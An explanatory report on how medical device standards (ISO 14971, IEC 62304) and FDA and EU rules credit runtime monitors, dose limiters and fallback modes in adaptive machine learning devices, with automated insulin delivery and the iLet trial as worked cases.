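# How medical device regulators treat runtime monitors for adaptive machine learning systems

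## What is a runtime monitor, and what makes a medical device adaptive?

Machine learning models now help medical devices read scans, predict deterioration and set drug doses. These models learn patterns from training data and can lose accuracy after sale as patients, equipment or clinical habits change. Manufacturers respond by retraining the models and monitoring them. A runtime monitor is a mechanism that checks a device's inputs, outputs or internal state during use and can warn the user, block an output or switch the device to a safer mode. Performance monitoring is a slower process in which a manufacturer or hospital tracks the model's accuracy, or the data it receives, over many patients to detect decline. Regulators in the United States and the European Union treat the two differently, though their documents often use "monitoring" for both.

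A hypothetical device illustrates the difference. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes software in an intensive care unit that receives electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen signals from bedside equipment. A model looks for patterns that occur at the onset of physiological instability. When it finds them, the device sounds an alarm so that staff can act before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer plans to modify the software later to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity (the share of real events that the alarm catches) and to make performance more even across patient groups. On the international scale that the paper uses, the alarm falls in the second-highest of four risk categories.

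### Where a monitor can sit

The earliest place to check is the input, before the model computes anything. A monitor there can confirm that all three signals are arriving, that a blood pressure value is physically possible, and that the electrocardiogram is not just noise from a loose electrode. This check takes moments, works on a single patient, and does not require knowing how accurate the model is. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, advises manufacturers to build in mechanisms that check whether the quality and quantity of inputs meet specification and that account for variation between sites. But a clean signal from a well-placed sensor will pass every range test even if the patient is unlike anyone in the training data.

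Out-of-distribution detection addresses that gap by comparing each new input with the training data and flagging it if it lies too far away. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes this method for medical images, along with deep ensembles, a related technique in which developers train several models for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. These techniques are needed because deep learning models tend to be overconfident, so a model's own output is often a poor guide to whether it can handle a case. Both can work on a single case as it arrives, but neither measures error. The model may be right about an unusual patient, and every model in an ensemble may give the same wrong answer for an ordinary-looking one. A stricter threshold catches more unusual cases but also withholds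 the model from more patients it would have handled well.

A limit on outputs allows the device to act on the model's result only within fixed bounds. This suits a device that doses a drug, because a cap limits the worst error on any one dose. It does much less for the alarm, whose only outputs are sound and silence, because silence is always permitted even though it is the more dangerous one to get wrong. A designer could add an independent rule that sounds the alarm whenever blood pressure falls below a set number, whatever the model's result. Such a rule is fast and easy to test, but it catches the model's failure only once the patient's blood pressure has fallen below that number, which may be well after the subtle early signs that the model is meant to detect.

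When a check trips, the device can switch to a fallback mode, which is a simpler, predictable way of operating. The alarm might stop using the model, revert to fixed thresholds and notify the nurses. The switch can be immediate, but a fallback mode doesn't detect problems itself, so it helps only if the check trips when it should. *Medical devices* (2026), a final draft of machine learning guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), accordingly advises manufacturers to include in the remaining risk any situations where a device could fail "silently", without notifying the user. A fallback also returns work to staff, who may be worse at spotting deterioration unaided after relying on the alarm for a year. IMDRF lists this gradual loss of clinical knowledge through over-reliance among the risks of AI devices.

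None of these mechanisms can establish how often the alarm is right. That requires comparing the device's outputs over many patients with a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether each patient became unstable. Only this kind of performance monitoring measures missed events and false alarms directly, but it is too slow to help the patients whose deterioration the device misses. Gilbert (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, observes that clinical follow-up after sale typically yields data on enough patients only months to years after a software change. An overall figure can also hide poor performance in a particular group, so IMDRF recommends separate indicators for demographic groups, disease subtypes and sites where feasible. Tracking only the inputs is quicker, because a change in patients' ages or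 in the make of sensor shows up before outcomes are known. But a shift in inputs doesn't always reduce accuracy, and accuracy can also fall for other reasons.

IMDRF instead separates "Operations and Monitoring", which covers continuous and often automated activities such as logging and alerting, from "Real-World Performance Evaluation", which covers structured studies that use the logged data to answer specific questions. Automated tracking of a model's accuracy belongs to "Operations and Monitoring", along with anomaly detection, although it never intervenes in an individual patient's care. Automation is therefore a poor test of what kind of monitoring a manufacturer has. A better test is whether the mechanism can change what happens to the patient currently connected to the device.

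### Drift, and three ways for a model to change

Drift is a change over time in patients, data or practice that can make a model less accurate, even though the model itself may not have changed. González and colleagues list the usual causes in imaging as new scanners or scanner settings, different image reconstruction software, a different patient population, and a disease that presents differently. On the intensive care ward, the equivalents might be a new make of oxygen sensor, an admissions policy that brings in sicker patients, or a drug that alters how the heart behaves before a collapse. The drug is the hardest case for a runtime monitor, because each signal can stay in range and resemble earlier data even though it now indicates something different about the patient.

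The FDA paper defines a locked model as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. Locking a model makes it easier to test but does not protect it from drift. In 2019 the agency noted that the machine learning software it had cleared or approved typically contained only locked algorithms. González and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data.

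Devices can change after sale in three ways. In the most familiar, the model stays locked and the manufacturer issues a new version when it chooses, perhaps after improving the model at its own site with data from the field. In planned retraining, the manufacturer fixes the data, the method and the tests beforehand. In one of the FDA's scenarios, the maker of the alarm retrains the model on newly collected data, tests it on a separate set and finds fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. It then updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without further review, because the agency has already accepted a plan that covers the change (now called a predetermined change control plan). Retraining can also be local. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 handbook chapter by Koen Cobbaert for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a hospital that starts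 to record two more blood markers and retrains its own copy of a sepsis model on them. The manufacturer has already shown that the markers are valid inputs, and the hospital follows the manufacturer's protocol.

The third way is learning during use, where the model's parameters change without a person approving each change. The RAPS chapter *Software as a Medical Device* describes software that calculates medication doses for one patient with Parkinson's disease, balancing tremor against side effects, and keeps adjusting as the disease progresses over months or years. The patient can also choose a lower dose on a given day, accepting more tremor in order to think more clearly. That choice changes a setting and involves no learning, as when a ward turns up an alarm's sensitivity. In learning during use, data from many patients can instead update one shared model, and those updates reach every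 device.

Planned retraining and learning during use both make a device adaptive in the broad sense that its algorithm changes after sale. The ISO draft distinguishes planned retraining from "continuous learning", which it notes other documents call "adaptive". The difference matters for monitors because planned retraining leaves a boundary between versions, at which the manufacturer can test the new model and its monitor together. The manufacturer needs to do this because a detector of unfamiliar data is only meaningful relative to the data that trained the current model. The manufacturer can also keep the old version in case it needs to roll back, and the draft suggests simulating a rollback to verify that the restored version performs as specified.

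When a device learns for a single patient, there is no such pause and no group of patients to average over. Premarket accuracy figures describe the model as shipped, and a few months later no patient may still be using that model. Safety then depends mostly on runtime limits. A shared model that learns from all patients supplies enough data to measure its performance, but a harmful change reaches all of them at once. IMDRF warns of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data for later learning, and of malicious data whose effects look like natural drift. It suggests that manufacturers of adaptive devices monitor the learning process as well as the results.

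The same distinction applies to human oversight. RAPS separates a person who controls which state of the model goes into clinical use from a person who controls the device during use, for example with an override or an emergency stop. A continuously learning device lacks the first kind of control but can still have the second.

### Hazards, risks and the order of controls

Manufacturers use the terms of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to argue that a device is safe. The standard, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. For the alarm, the hazard might be a false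 "stable" result. The hazardous situation arises when a patient is deteriorating and the staff rely on the alarm's silence, and the harm is organ damage or death. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, the convener of the standard's working group, adds the two terms that matter most for monitors. Risk control means choosing and implementing measures that reduce risks to specified levels or keep them there, and residual risk is the risk that remains afterwards.

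The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. Manufacturers must set their own criteria and verify both that each control is in place and that it works. A monitor on the alarm would mainly reduce the probability of harm, because a wrong result would be less likely to go unnoticed. It would do little to reduce the severity, since a missed collapse would be just as harmful. A cap on a drug dose can reduce both the probability and the severity of harm.

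Manufacturers must consider controls in an order of priority, which the ISO draft illustrates for machine learning:

1. Inherently safe design and manufacture, such as the choice of model, checks on the training data, and data entry fields that accept only realistic values.
2. Protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process, such as alarm signals, cross-checks of the model's output, and human oversight with a means of intervening.
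3. Information for safety and, where appropriate, training, such as on-screen warnings and a strategy for handing control from the device to the user.

Most runtime monitors belong in the second group. A simple input check can qualify as safe design, while a monitor that only displays a caution may count only as information. The draft covers accuracy tracking under post-production activities. If the manufacturer considers such tracking necessary for safety, the risk management plan must specify the methods and the data to collect.

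### How a device reaches the market

The FDA has three main routes to market, and the choice depends on a device's risk and novelty. In a 510(k) notification, as Gilbert notes, the manufacturer claims substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predecessor. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, often with special controls, which are requirements that bind every device of that type. Later manufacturers can then use the 510(k) route by comparing their devices with the first. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices and requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness with evidence from the device itself, usually including clinical studies. Changes after sale can bring a device back for review. For 510(k) devices, the FDA paper lists three kinds of software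 change that may require a new submission: those that create or alter a risk of significant harm, significantly affect clinical function or performance, or alter a control against significant harm. A monitor that counts as a risk control can therefore become harder to modify.

In the EU, no central agency approves most devices. The manufacturer compiles technical documentation and, for all but the lowest-risk devices, hires a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to assess whether devices meet the law. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the documentation and issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then apply the CE mark and sell the device across the EU. A significantly changed device needs a new assessment before it goes on the market, and RAPS notes that a hospital building a machine learning device for its own use must also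 check for significant changes. Notified bodies have had limited capacity. González and colleagues report that in July 2023 only seven of 35 notified bodies tracked by one consultancy offered an audit within a year, which gave manufacturers a reason to postpone even necessary model updates.

### Three meanings of "credit"

Suppose the maker of the alarm adds a detector for unfamiliar patients and a programme that tracks accuracy across hospitals. Regulators can give credit for these in three ways. First, a reviewer may accept the manufacturer's reasoning that the monitor reduces residual risk. Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, a control may also affect the safety class, which determines how much development work the manufacturer must document. Second, a regulator may accept a smaller study before sale, or allow a later update without a new submission, because monitoring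 will follow. Third, a regulator may accept the monitoring as meeting a law or special control that requires it.

A manufacturer can be required to track accuracy and still get no reduction in the risk it must record for a missed collapse. The FDA's nonbinding discussion paper does not separate these two roles for monitoring. It uses the language of risk control, describing real-world monitoring as a way to "mitigate the risk" of modifications, and it also makes monitoring one of the conditions for updating a device without a new review. But an agency may accept monitoring in exchange for faster updates because it expects to learn of a failure in time to correct it, without believing that the next patient is any safer.

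## When do ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 let a monitor lower a device's risk?

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can claim that a monitor lowers a device's residual risk by showing that the monitor works, whether it is inside or outside the software it checks. Under IEC 62304, a monitor can also lower the safety class of the software it checks, but only if it is outside that software.

### The three safety classes

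Clause 4.3 of the consolidated standard, IEC (2015), sorts software by the worst harm it could contribute to. The dividing line is serious injury, meaning an injury or illness that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such damage.

| Class | Risk that remains after external controls | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or an acceptable risk | Planning, requirements, system testing, maintenance, configuration management |
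| B | Unacceptable risk of non-serious injury | All of the above, plus architecture, unit verification, integration testing and software risk analysis |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | All of the above, plus detailed design of each unit, segregation, and extra unit checks such as fault handling |

LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*, from a maker of software testing tools, shows the amended classification steps as a flowchart:

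1. The software starts in class C by default.
2. The manufacturer considers whether a failure of the software could lead to a hazardous situation. If it could not, the software is class A.
3. If it could, the manufacturer evaluates the controls outside the software. If those controls make the risk from a failure acceptable, the software is again class A.
4. If the risk is still unacceptable, the severity of the possible injury decides between B and C.

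Because IEC 62304 considers severity last, an external control can move software from Class C directly to Class A. It can also move software from Class C to Class B by limiting the harm, for example if a pump physically cannot deliver enough of a drug to cause serious injury.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 let only hardware controls lower the software's safety class. *Amendment 1* (2015) introduced what it calls a risk-based approach, and a note to clause 4.3 now lists hardware, an independent software system, health care procedures and "other means" as possible external controls. A dose limiter that runs as its own software system qualifies, and a pharmacist who checks every dose might too. A manufacturer can also redesign the device to add such a control and then reclassify the software.

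A programme that tracks accuracy over many patients also sits outside the software, but it probably could not lower the class. Step 3 concerns what happens after the software has failed, and by then such a programme is too slow to protect the patient. IEC 62304 covers this work under maintenance and problem resolution, where manufacturers must monitor feedback, evaluate how each reported problem affects safety, and look for trends.

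### Assuming that the software fails

The classification steps do not consider how often the software fails. The 2006 text required manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 100 percent. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes the amended wording as "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1" and notes that it applies when determining the safety class.

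The Johner Institute thinks the assumption does not extend to the risk estimate under ISO 14971, and advises manufacturers to use realistic probabilities there. It argues that assuming a failure on every use would make the risk of almost any stand-alone software unacceptable, and that a single passed test disproves the assumption. But Annex B of IEC 62304 says there is no consensus on how to estimate the probability of a software failure, and recommends setting it to 1 when such a failure is part of the sequence leading to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer can still use any estimates it has for the other events in the sequence.

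Annex B is guidance, so the assumption that software failure is 100 percent likely is mandatory for the safety class but only recommended for the risk estimate. A manufacturer that enters a measured failure rate in its risk file does not violate IEC 62304, but it should expect to defend the number. According to the Johner Institute, some auditors still insist on 100 percent.

The caution exists because software does not fail at random as a worn part does. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* concludes from this that manufacturers most often need to judge software risks on severity alone. ISO's draft guidance on machine learning recommends the same wherever the probability of harm cannot be estimated, which it notes may be true of some machine learning risks.

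A learned model fits this reasoning less well than ordinary code does. A programming defect may stay hidden until a rare combination of inputs triggers it, and nobody knows how rare that combination is. But a manufacturer can measure a model's error rate on a large set of test patients. That rate holds only for the version tested and patients like those in the test set, so drift or retraining can make it wrong.

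Annex B lets field experience replace the assumption only for legacy software, which is already legally on sale but lacks evidence that its development met the current standard. A manufacturer may estimate the failure probability of such software from post-production data, so a record of past performance can lower the estimated risk. But a manufacturer that changes the software must consider whether the change invalidates the record, and one that retrains a model every few months would have to do so each time.

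### A dose limiter, worked through

Suppose a model calculates drug doses, and a separate limiter blocks any dose that is too high for the patient's latest blood reading. The model gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 uses, or 100 times per million. The limiter catches 95% of them:

1/10,000 × 0.05 = 5 dangerous doses per million uses

This calculation assumes that the limiter works equally well whatever caused the error. Now suppose that half of the dangerous doses come from a faulty blood sensor, and that the same sensor feeds the limiter. The limiter compares each of those 50 doses with the same wrong reading, finds them reasonable and lets them all through. It still catches 95% of the other 50, missing 2.5 on average:

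50 + (50 × 0.05) = 52.5 dangerous doses per million uses

The limiter's overall catch rate has fallen from 95% to 47.5%, and the remaining risk is more than ten times as high. Tightening the limiter's rules would barely reduce the risk, because even a limiter that caught all the other errors would still miss the 50 caused by the sensor. Adding a second sensor would reduce it much more.

These figures count dangerous doses, which are hazardous situations. To get the probability of harm, the manufacturer multiplies each figure by the chance that a dangerous dose injures the patient. If that chance is one in ten, the two cases give 0.5 and 5.25 injuries per million uses.

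The same limiter can greatly reduce the estimated residual risk without changing the model's safety class. To assign the class, the manufacturer must assume that the model fails, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 no longer applies. The limiter then lets through one dangerous dose in 20, or about one in two with the shared sensor. If an overdose could kill, it would be difficult to call either rate acceptable, so the model probably stays in class C. To reach class A, the manufacturer would need a control with almost complete coverage, such as a physical limit on what the pump can deliver.

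### What the manufacturer must show

The manufacturer verifies that the limiter is in place by confirming that the released device blocks an out-of-range dose, and verifies that it works by providing evidence for the 95% figure.

Collecting that evidence from clinical use would be slow, since it takes about a million uses to produce 100 dangerous doses. The manufacturer will have to simulate them instead, and ISO's draft accepts synthetic data under simulated conditions of use for this purpose. If the limiter stops 95 of 100 simulated dangerous doses, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate still runs from about 89% to 98%, so the remaining risk in the independent case could plausibly be about 1.6 to 11 per million uses.

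The simulation must also reproduce the causes of the errors. If testers feed the limiter dangerous doses together with correct blood readings, they will measure 95% and miss the errors caused by the shared sensor. The test plan can reasonably start with the causes that IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to consider, as appropriate, for class B and C software. These include hardware failures, defects elsewhere in the software, incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse.

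A control can also create new risks, and both standards require the manufacturer to look for them. Suppose the limiter wrongly blocks one safe dose in 1,000. Per million uses, it then stops 95 dangerous doses and about 1,000 safe ones. That may be a good trade for a drug that can wait an hour, but a very bad one for a drug that is keeping up a patient's blood pressure. Staff who see ten false alarms for every real one may also start to override them all. ISO's draft recommends usability evaluation to verify that people can use an intervention feature, which testing the software alone cannot show.

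The limiter's own software also needs a class. Under clause 7.2, the manufacturer classifies software that implements a control according to the risk it controls, so a limiter that guards against fatal overdoses is class C, however short its code. When a control moves the model out of class C, the manufacturer in effect has to do the class C work on the control instead. This is worthwhile when the limiter consists of a few fixed rules that engineers can design and check in detail, but much less so when the monitor is itself a neural network that detects unfamiliar patients.

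Taken literally, Annex B's assumption would also apply to the limiter's software, so no software monitor could reduce a device's estimated risk. Clause 4.3 avoids this by accepting an independent software system as an external control. The standard seems to rely on careful development to keep defects in the limiter rare, but it sets no number for them. The 5% in the example covers only dangerous doses that a correctly working limiter passes because they fall within its bounds.

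Finally, the manufacturer must control the versions of both parts. It must identify each controlled item, change it only after approving a change request, and repeat any verification that the change invalidates. The standard's definition of a software item includes control data, so the limiter's thresholds arguably need the same treatment as its code.

When the manufacturer retrains the model, clause 7.4 of IEC 62304 requires it to analyse whether the change could interfere with existing risk controls, but only for software in classes B and C. If an external limiter has lowered the model to class A, the standard no longer explicitly requires the manufacturer to check whether a new model undermines that limiter. Other duties partly cover this check. For software of every class, the manufacturer must analyse changes for new causes of hazardous situations and redo any affected work, including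 the classification.

### Monitors inside the same software

Many monitors run as a module beside the model, within one software system. Such a monitor is not external to the system, so it cannot lower the system's class, but it may lower the model's class. A manufacturer can divide a system into items, which inherit the system's class unless the manufacturer documents how it has segregated them. Clause 4.3 then applies to each item as it would to a whole system. On this reading, a segregated limiter is external to the model and can lower the model's class, while the limiter stays in class C. The system also stays in class C, because the highest class of any component determines the system's class, as the Johner Institute explains.

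IEC 62304 treats segregation as any mechanism that prevents one software item from negatively affecting another. Its example is two items on separate processors with no shared resources, though it accepts other methods if the architecture makes them effective. For class C software, the manufacturer must identify the segregation needed for risk control and state how it ensures that the segregation works. For the limiter, the manufacturer would have to show that a fault in the model cannot overwrite the limiter's memory, use up its processing time, or send a dose to the pump without going through the limiter. If the manufacturer cannot show this, the model keeps the higher class.

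Even when segregation keeps the model and the limiter on separate processors, with neither able to disturb the other, both can act on the same wrong sensor reading. A similar problem arises when a manufacturer trains a model and its monitor on the same mislabelled data. The note to clause 4.3 refers to an "independent" software system, but the standard's list of definitions does not include the word. The manufacturer has to find shared causes of failure through its risk analysis, and an assessor who checks only the software architecture could easily miss them.

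### The FDA's documentation levels

The FDA uses a different order. Its nonbinding guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), describes the software documentation that manufacturers should submit for review. This guidance replaced the three "levels of concern" in the agency's 2005 guidance with two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced (Innolitics, *2023 FDA Guidance*, 2023).

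The 2021 draft proposed the Enhanced level for software whose failure would present a probable risk of death or serious injury. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues a Draft Guidance for Content of Premarket Submissions* reports that both the draft and the 2005 guidance called for assessing this risk before any risk controls are applied. StarFish Medical, a device design company, pointed out that this conflicts with IEC 62304, which classifies software after controls are applied, and warned that the same software could need different documentation under each.

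If the pump physically cannot deliver a harmful dose, the dosing model could be class A under IEC 62304. Under the draft's test, it would still need Enhanced documentation, which StarFish Medical describes as including full protocols and reports for unit and integration tests. In a US submission, the manufacturer can still use the pump's limit in the risk management file to argue that the residual risk is acceptable. Setting the documentation level before counting risk controls also helps reviewers, because a manufacturer cannot use an untested claim about a monitor to justify sending them less evidence.

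### Where machine learning strains the standards

IEC 62304 is based on the premise that testing alone cannot show software to be safe, so it requires engineers to write requirements, design an architecture and, for the higher safety classes, verify each unit. This works less well for a learned model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its training data. The code that runs the model may be short and correct even when the dose is wrong, and dividing a neural network into units would reveal little about why. The Johner Institute notes that manufacturers must specify and validate machine learning libraries as "software of unknown provenance", the standard's term for components not developed for the device. This helps find faults in the libraries, but it does not show whether the patients in the training data resemble those the device will treat.

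Learning during use causes a more direct conflict, because any change to a controlled item must be approved first. Planned retraining can meet this rule because the manufacturer can approve each new version, but continuous learning has no approval step. A manufacturer might try to control only the learning algorithm and the limits on what it may change, and treat the parameters as data. It is unclear whether an assessor would accept this, and the manufacturer would still need some record of which parameters were in use for each patient.

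Even planned retraining can make an unchanged monitor less effective. Suppose the new dosing model makes only 50 dangerous errors per million uses instead of 100, but its errors are subtler, and 20% of them now fall within the limiter's bounds. The remaining risk is 50 × 0.2 = 10 per million, twice what it was before, even though the model makes fewer dangerous errors. The manufacturer can discover this only by measuring the limiter's catch rate again with the new model.

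Two guidance documents apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. One is AAMI TIR34971, known in Britain as BS/AAMI 34971. The other is the ISO draft, ISO/TS 24971-2, which credits the AAMI document with "valuable input" and went to a vote that closed on 21 May 2026. The ISO draft leaves the requirements of ISO 14971 unchanged. Where a manufacturer needs updates or retraining to manage risk, it recommends that the risk management plan set out:

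- the criteria for starting an update or retraining;
- how often the manufacturer applies those criteria, which may be occasionally, at set intervals or continuously;
- the steps in the retraining itself, possibly including a way to return to an earlier version.

The draft also advises manufacturers to document the acceptable range of performance and to set acceptance criteria at the start of development so that test results cannot influence them. A manufacturer that restores an earlier version should check that doing so neither introduces new risks nor increases existing ones. This advice gives performance monitoring a clear standard, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much a monitor reduces risk or resolve the approval problem under IEC 62304.

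Guidance from Xavier University, which the Johner Institute summarises, is more specific about continuous learning. It recommends that manufacturers limit how far an algorithm may change, check the quality of new data before the system learns from it, and design the device to report its own performance. It also recommends letting users refuse an update or return to an earlier version. The limits on change are probably the most useful for a risk assessment, because they let the manufacturer test models near the edge of the permitted range before sale. Without such limits, it is hard to specify what the monitor needs to detect.

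### The second edition of IEC 62304

The IEC is slowly revising the standard. The committees dropped an earlier attempt, the IEC's *Health software* (2021). In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on a 2025 committee draft and was preparing a second one. The institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, slightly later than the IEC's forecast of October 2028.

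Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gives a much faster timetable, with the final-draft phase starting on 22 May 2026 and publication possible from late 2026. The slower timetable seems more likely, given the number of comments and the IEC's forecast. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, still describes the new edition as a draft that manufacturers cannot use instead of the published standard to claim conformity.

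The proposal that most affects monitors would replace the three classes with two levels of process rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. Today, a control that reduces the possible harm from serious to non-serious injury moves software from class C to class B. Under the draft, that control would leave the software in Level II, and only a control that made the remaining risk acceptable would move it to Level I. The Johner Institute reports discussion of letting manufacturers use their software development plans to keep something like classes B and C within Level II, which would preserve some of the present benefit.

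## Which adapting devices already rely on automatic limits and fallback modes?

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest case. The software doses a dangerous drug every few minutes, some versions keep adjusting themselves to the patient, and the FDA requires manufacturers to show that the software handles faults safely. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Designers can't make the software safe simply by having it give less, because too little insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill.

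### The loop, and what adapts

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. Later readings reflect that dose, which closes the loop. Most controllers start from settings that a clinician enters, such as the patient's background ("basal") rate of insulin and the amount needed for each gram of carbohydrate.

The iLet, made by the US company Beta Bionics, needs only the patient's body weight to start, according to the FDA's clearance file (2023). Every five minutes, it takes a glucose reading and calculates an insulin dose. One algorithm adapts the basal rate, a second adapts the correction doses for high glucose, and a third adapts the doses for meals. The user reports whether a breakfast, lunch or dinner contains the usual amount of carbohydrates, more than usual or less than usual, rather than counting them.

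The file describes the result as "lifelong adaptive learning". The iLet's controller updates its estimate of the patient's needs without anyone approving the change, so the same glucose reading can produce a different dose in June than in March. This learning happens during use and is confined to one patient. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of these systems, describes adaptive learning in Medtronic's 780G as well. That device builds on a standard industrial controller, which responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

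### The limits that stay fixed

The iLet's learned estimates can move only within fixed bounds. The device caps its basal rate at 11.5 units of insulin an hour, an automatic correction based on the sensor at 3 units, a meal dose at 24 units, and any single dose at 30 units. The user can set the glucose target only to 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL.

These caps don't depend on the sensor, so a false reading cannot disable them, but they can still let a harmful dose through. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, the sensor wrongly reads 300, and a simple controller targets 120. The controller calculates a correction of 3.6 units, the cap reduces it to 3, and the patient's glucose falls by 150 to a dangerous 30 mg/dL. The same cap would be far too high for a small child, who might be twice as sensitive to insulin. Real controllers also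 account for trends and earlier doses, and may apply tighter limits internally.

The iLet's hourly cap of 11.5 units allows up to 276 units of basal insulin in 24 hours, several times what most adults with type 1 diabetes use. The main protection against a slow overdose is therefore the controller's response to falling glucose, which includes suspending basal insulin.

Suspension is also available as a much simpler product. The FDA's *Product Classification* database has a category for software that stops and restarts insulin at specified glucose thresholds. In February 2026, the agency cleared Medtronic software that responds to predicted low glucose (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). Suspension works quickly, but it can't remove insulin that the patient has already received. Like the dose limiter in the earlier example, it shares a sensor with the dosing algorithm, so one falsely high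 reading can both cause an overdose and prevent the suspension.

Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. The user then receives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin until a valid reading arrives, according to the FDA's summary as reproduced by Innolitics. The user can also switch the algorithm off and run the pump manually, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025).

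The iLet instead continues with basal insulin based on the patient's past requirements. The user can still announce meals and enter fingerstick measurements, which the software treats as sensor readings. The FDA file advises using this mode for as short a time as possible. The mode keeps treatment tailored to the patient, but it relies more on what the device has learned than a preset rate would. If the iLet has overestimated the patient's basal need, the fallback mode starts with the same error, and only a fingerstick reading is likely to reveal it.

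### What the FDA requires of these controllers

The FDA created the interoperable automated glycemic controller device type in December 2019, when it granted a De Novo request for Control-IQ, a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care. "Interoperable" means that the controller can work with sensors and pumps from other manufacturers. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote the special controls for the device type into federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. Several of these special controls concern faults, and one concerns performance monitoring.

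| Clause | What it requires | Use as a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1)(vi) | Measures that keep therapy safe when communication fails or resumes, with test results | Fallback and fault handling |
| (b)(2) | Risk controls for system hazards, with evidence that they cover every hazard and work in the final design | Any limit the manufacturer relies on |
| (b)(3)(iii) | Exchange of information such as battery level, sensor life and error conditions | Fault detection |
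| (b)(3)(iv) | Safe operation when incoming data fall outside specified bounds | Input checking |
| (b)(4) | Stored records of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections | Investigation afterwards |
| (b)(1)(i)(C) | Data collection after sale, where the FDA considers it necessary | Performance monitoring |

No clause in the regulation sets a maximum dose, requires suspension at low glucose or mentions learning. A manufacturer that relies on a dose cap must validate it under clause (b)(2), but the manufacturer chooses the number. The regulation is more specific about the glucose sensors and pumps that the controller uses. The FDA must have cleared them under their own special controls, unless it accepts an alternative.

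The classification order also lists measures to address each risk. For harm from an inappropriate dose, these are clinical data, software validation, user training and labelling. The order lists validated risk controls under two other risks, hidden software flaws and lost communication. The FDA thus relies mainly on clinical evidence to show that the doses are right, and on risk controls to handle failures.

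These controllers can still qualify for a lower risk class in the US, a kind of credit that the software standards don't offer. US law puts new device types into class III, the highest-risk class, by default. The FDA moved this type to class II because it judged that the special controls, together with the general rules for all devices, gave reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A controller that doesn't meet the special controls is in class III, so validated fault handling is one of the conditions for avoiding premarket approval. In the EU, by contrast, the classification rules name closed-loop systems as an example of class III devices, according to the Johner Institute's *Closed-loop systems*.

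### The iLet's pivotal trial

The main evidence for the iLet comes from a randomised trial at 16 US centres. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports on 326 people aged 6 to 79 who used either the iLet or their usual treatment for 13 weeks. Everyone had a continuous glucose sensor, and 30% of the usual-care group already used an automated system. Participants and staff knew which treatment each person received. The main outcome was glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months.

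| Outcome | iLet (219 people) | Usual care (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glycated haemoglobin, start to end | 7.9% to 7.3% | 7.7% to 7.7% |
| Mean time at 70–180 mg/dL | 65% | 54% |
| Median time below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 10 events | 3 events |
| Reported episodes of high glucose | 214 | 2 |

After adjustment, glycated haemoglobin was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6), and its users spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. The benefit appeared within four weeks and held steady, which is somewhat reassuring about the algorithm's learning. However, 13 weeks is a short test of an algorithm meant to adapt for life.

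The safety results are less certain. Severe hypoglycaemia, defined as episodes in which the person needed someone else's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual care. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.39), but 13 events are too few to show that the rates are similar. By a rough calculation from the counts, the iLet's rate could be anywhere from about half to six times that of usual care. The sensor data are more reassuring, since time below 54 mg/dL was almost the same in both groups.

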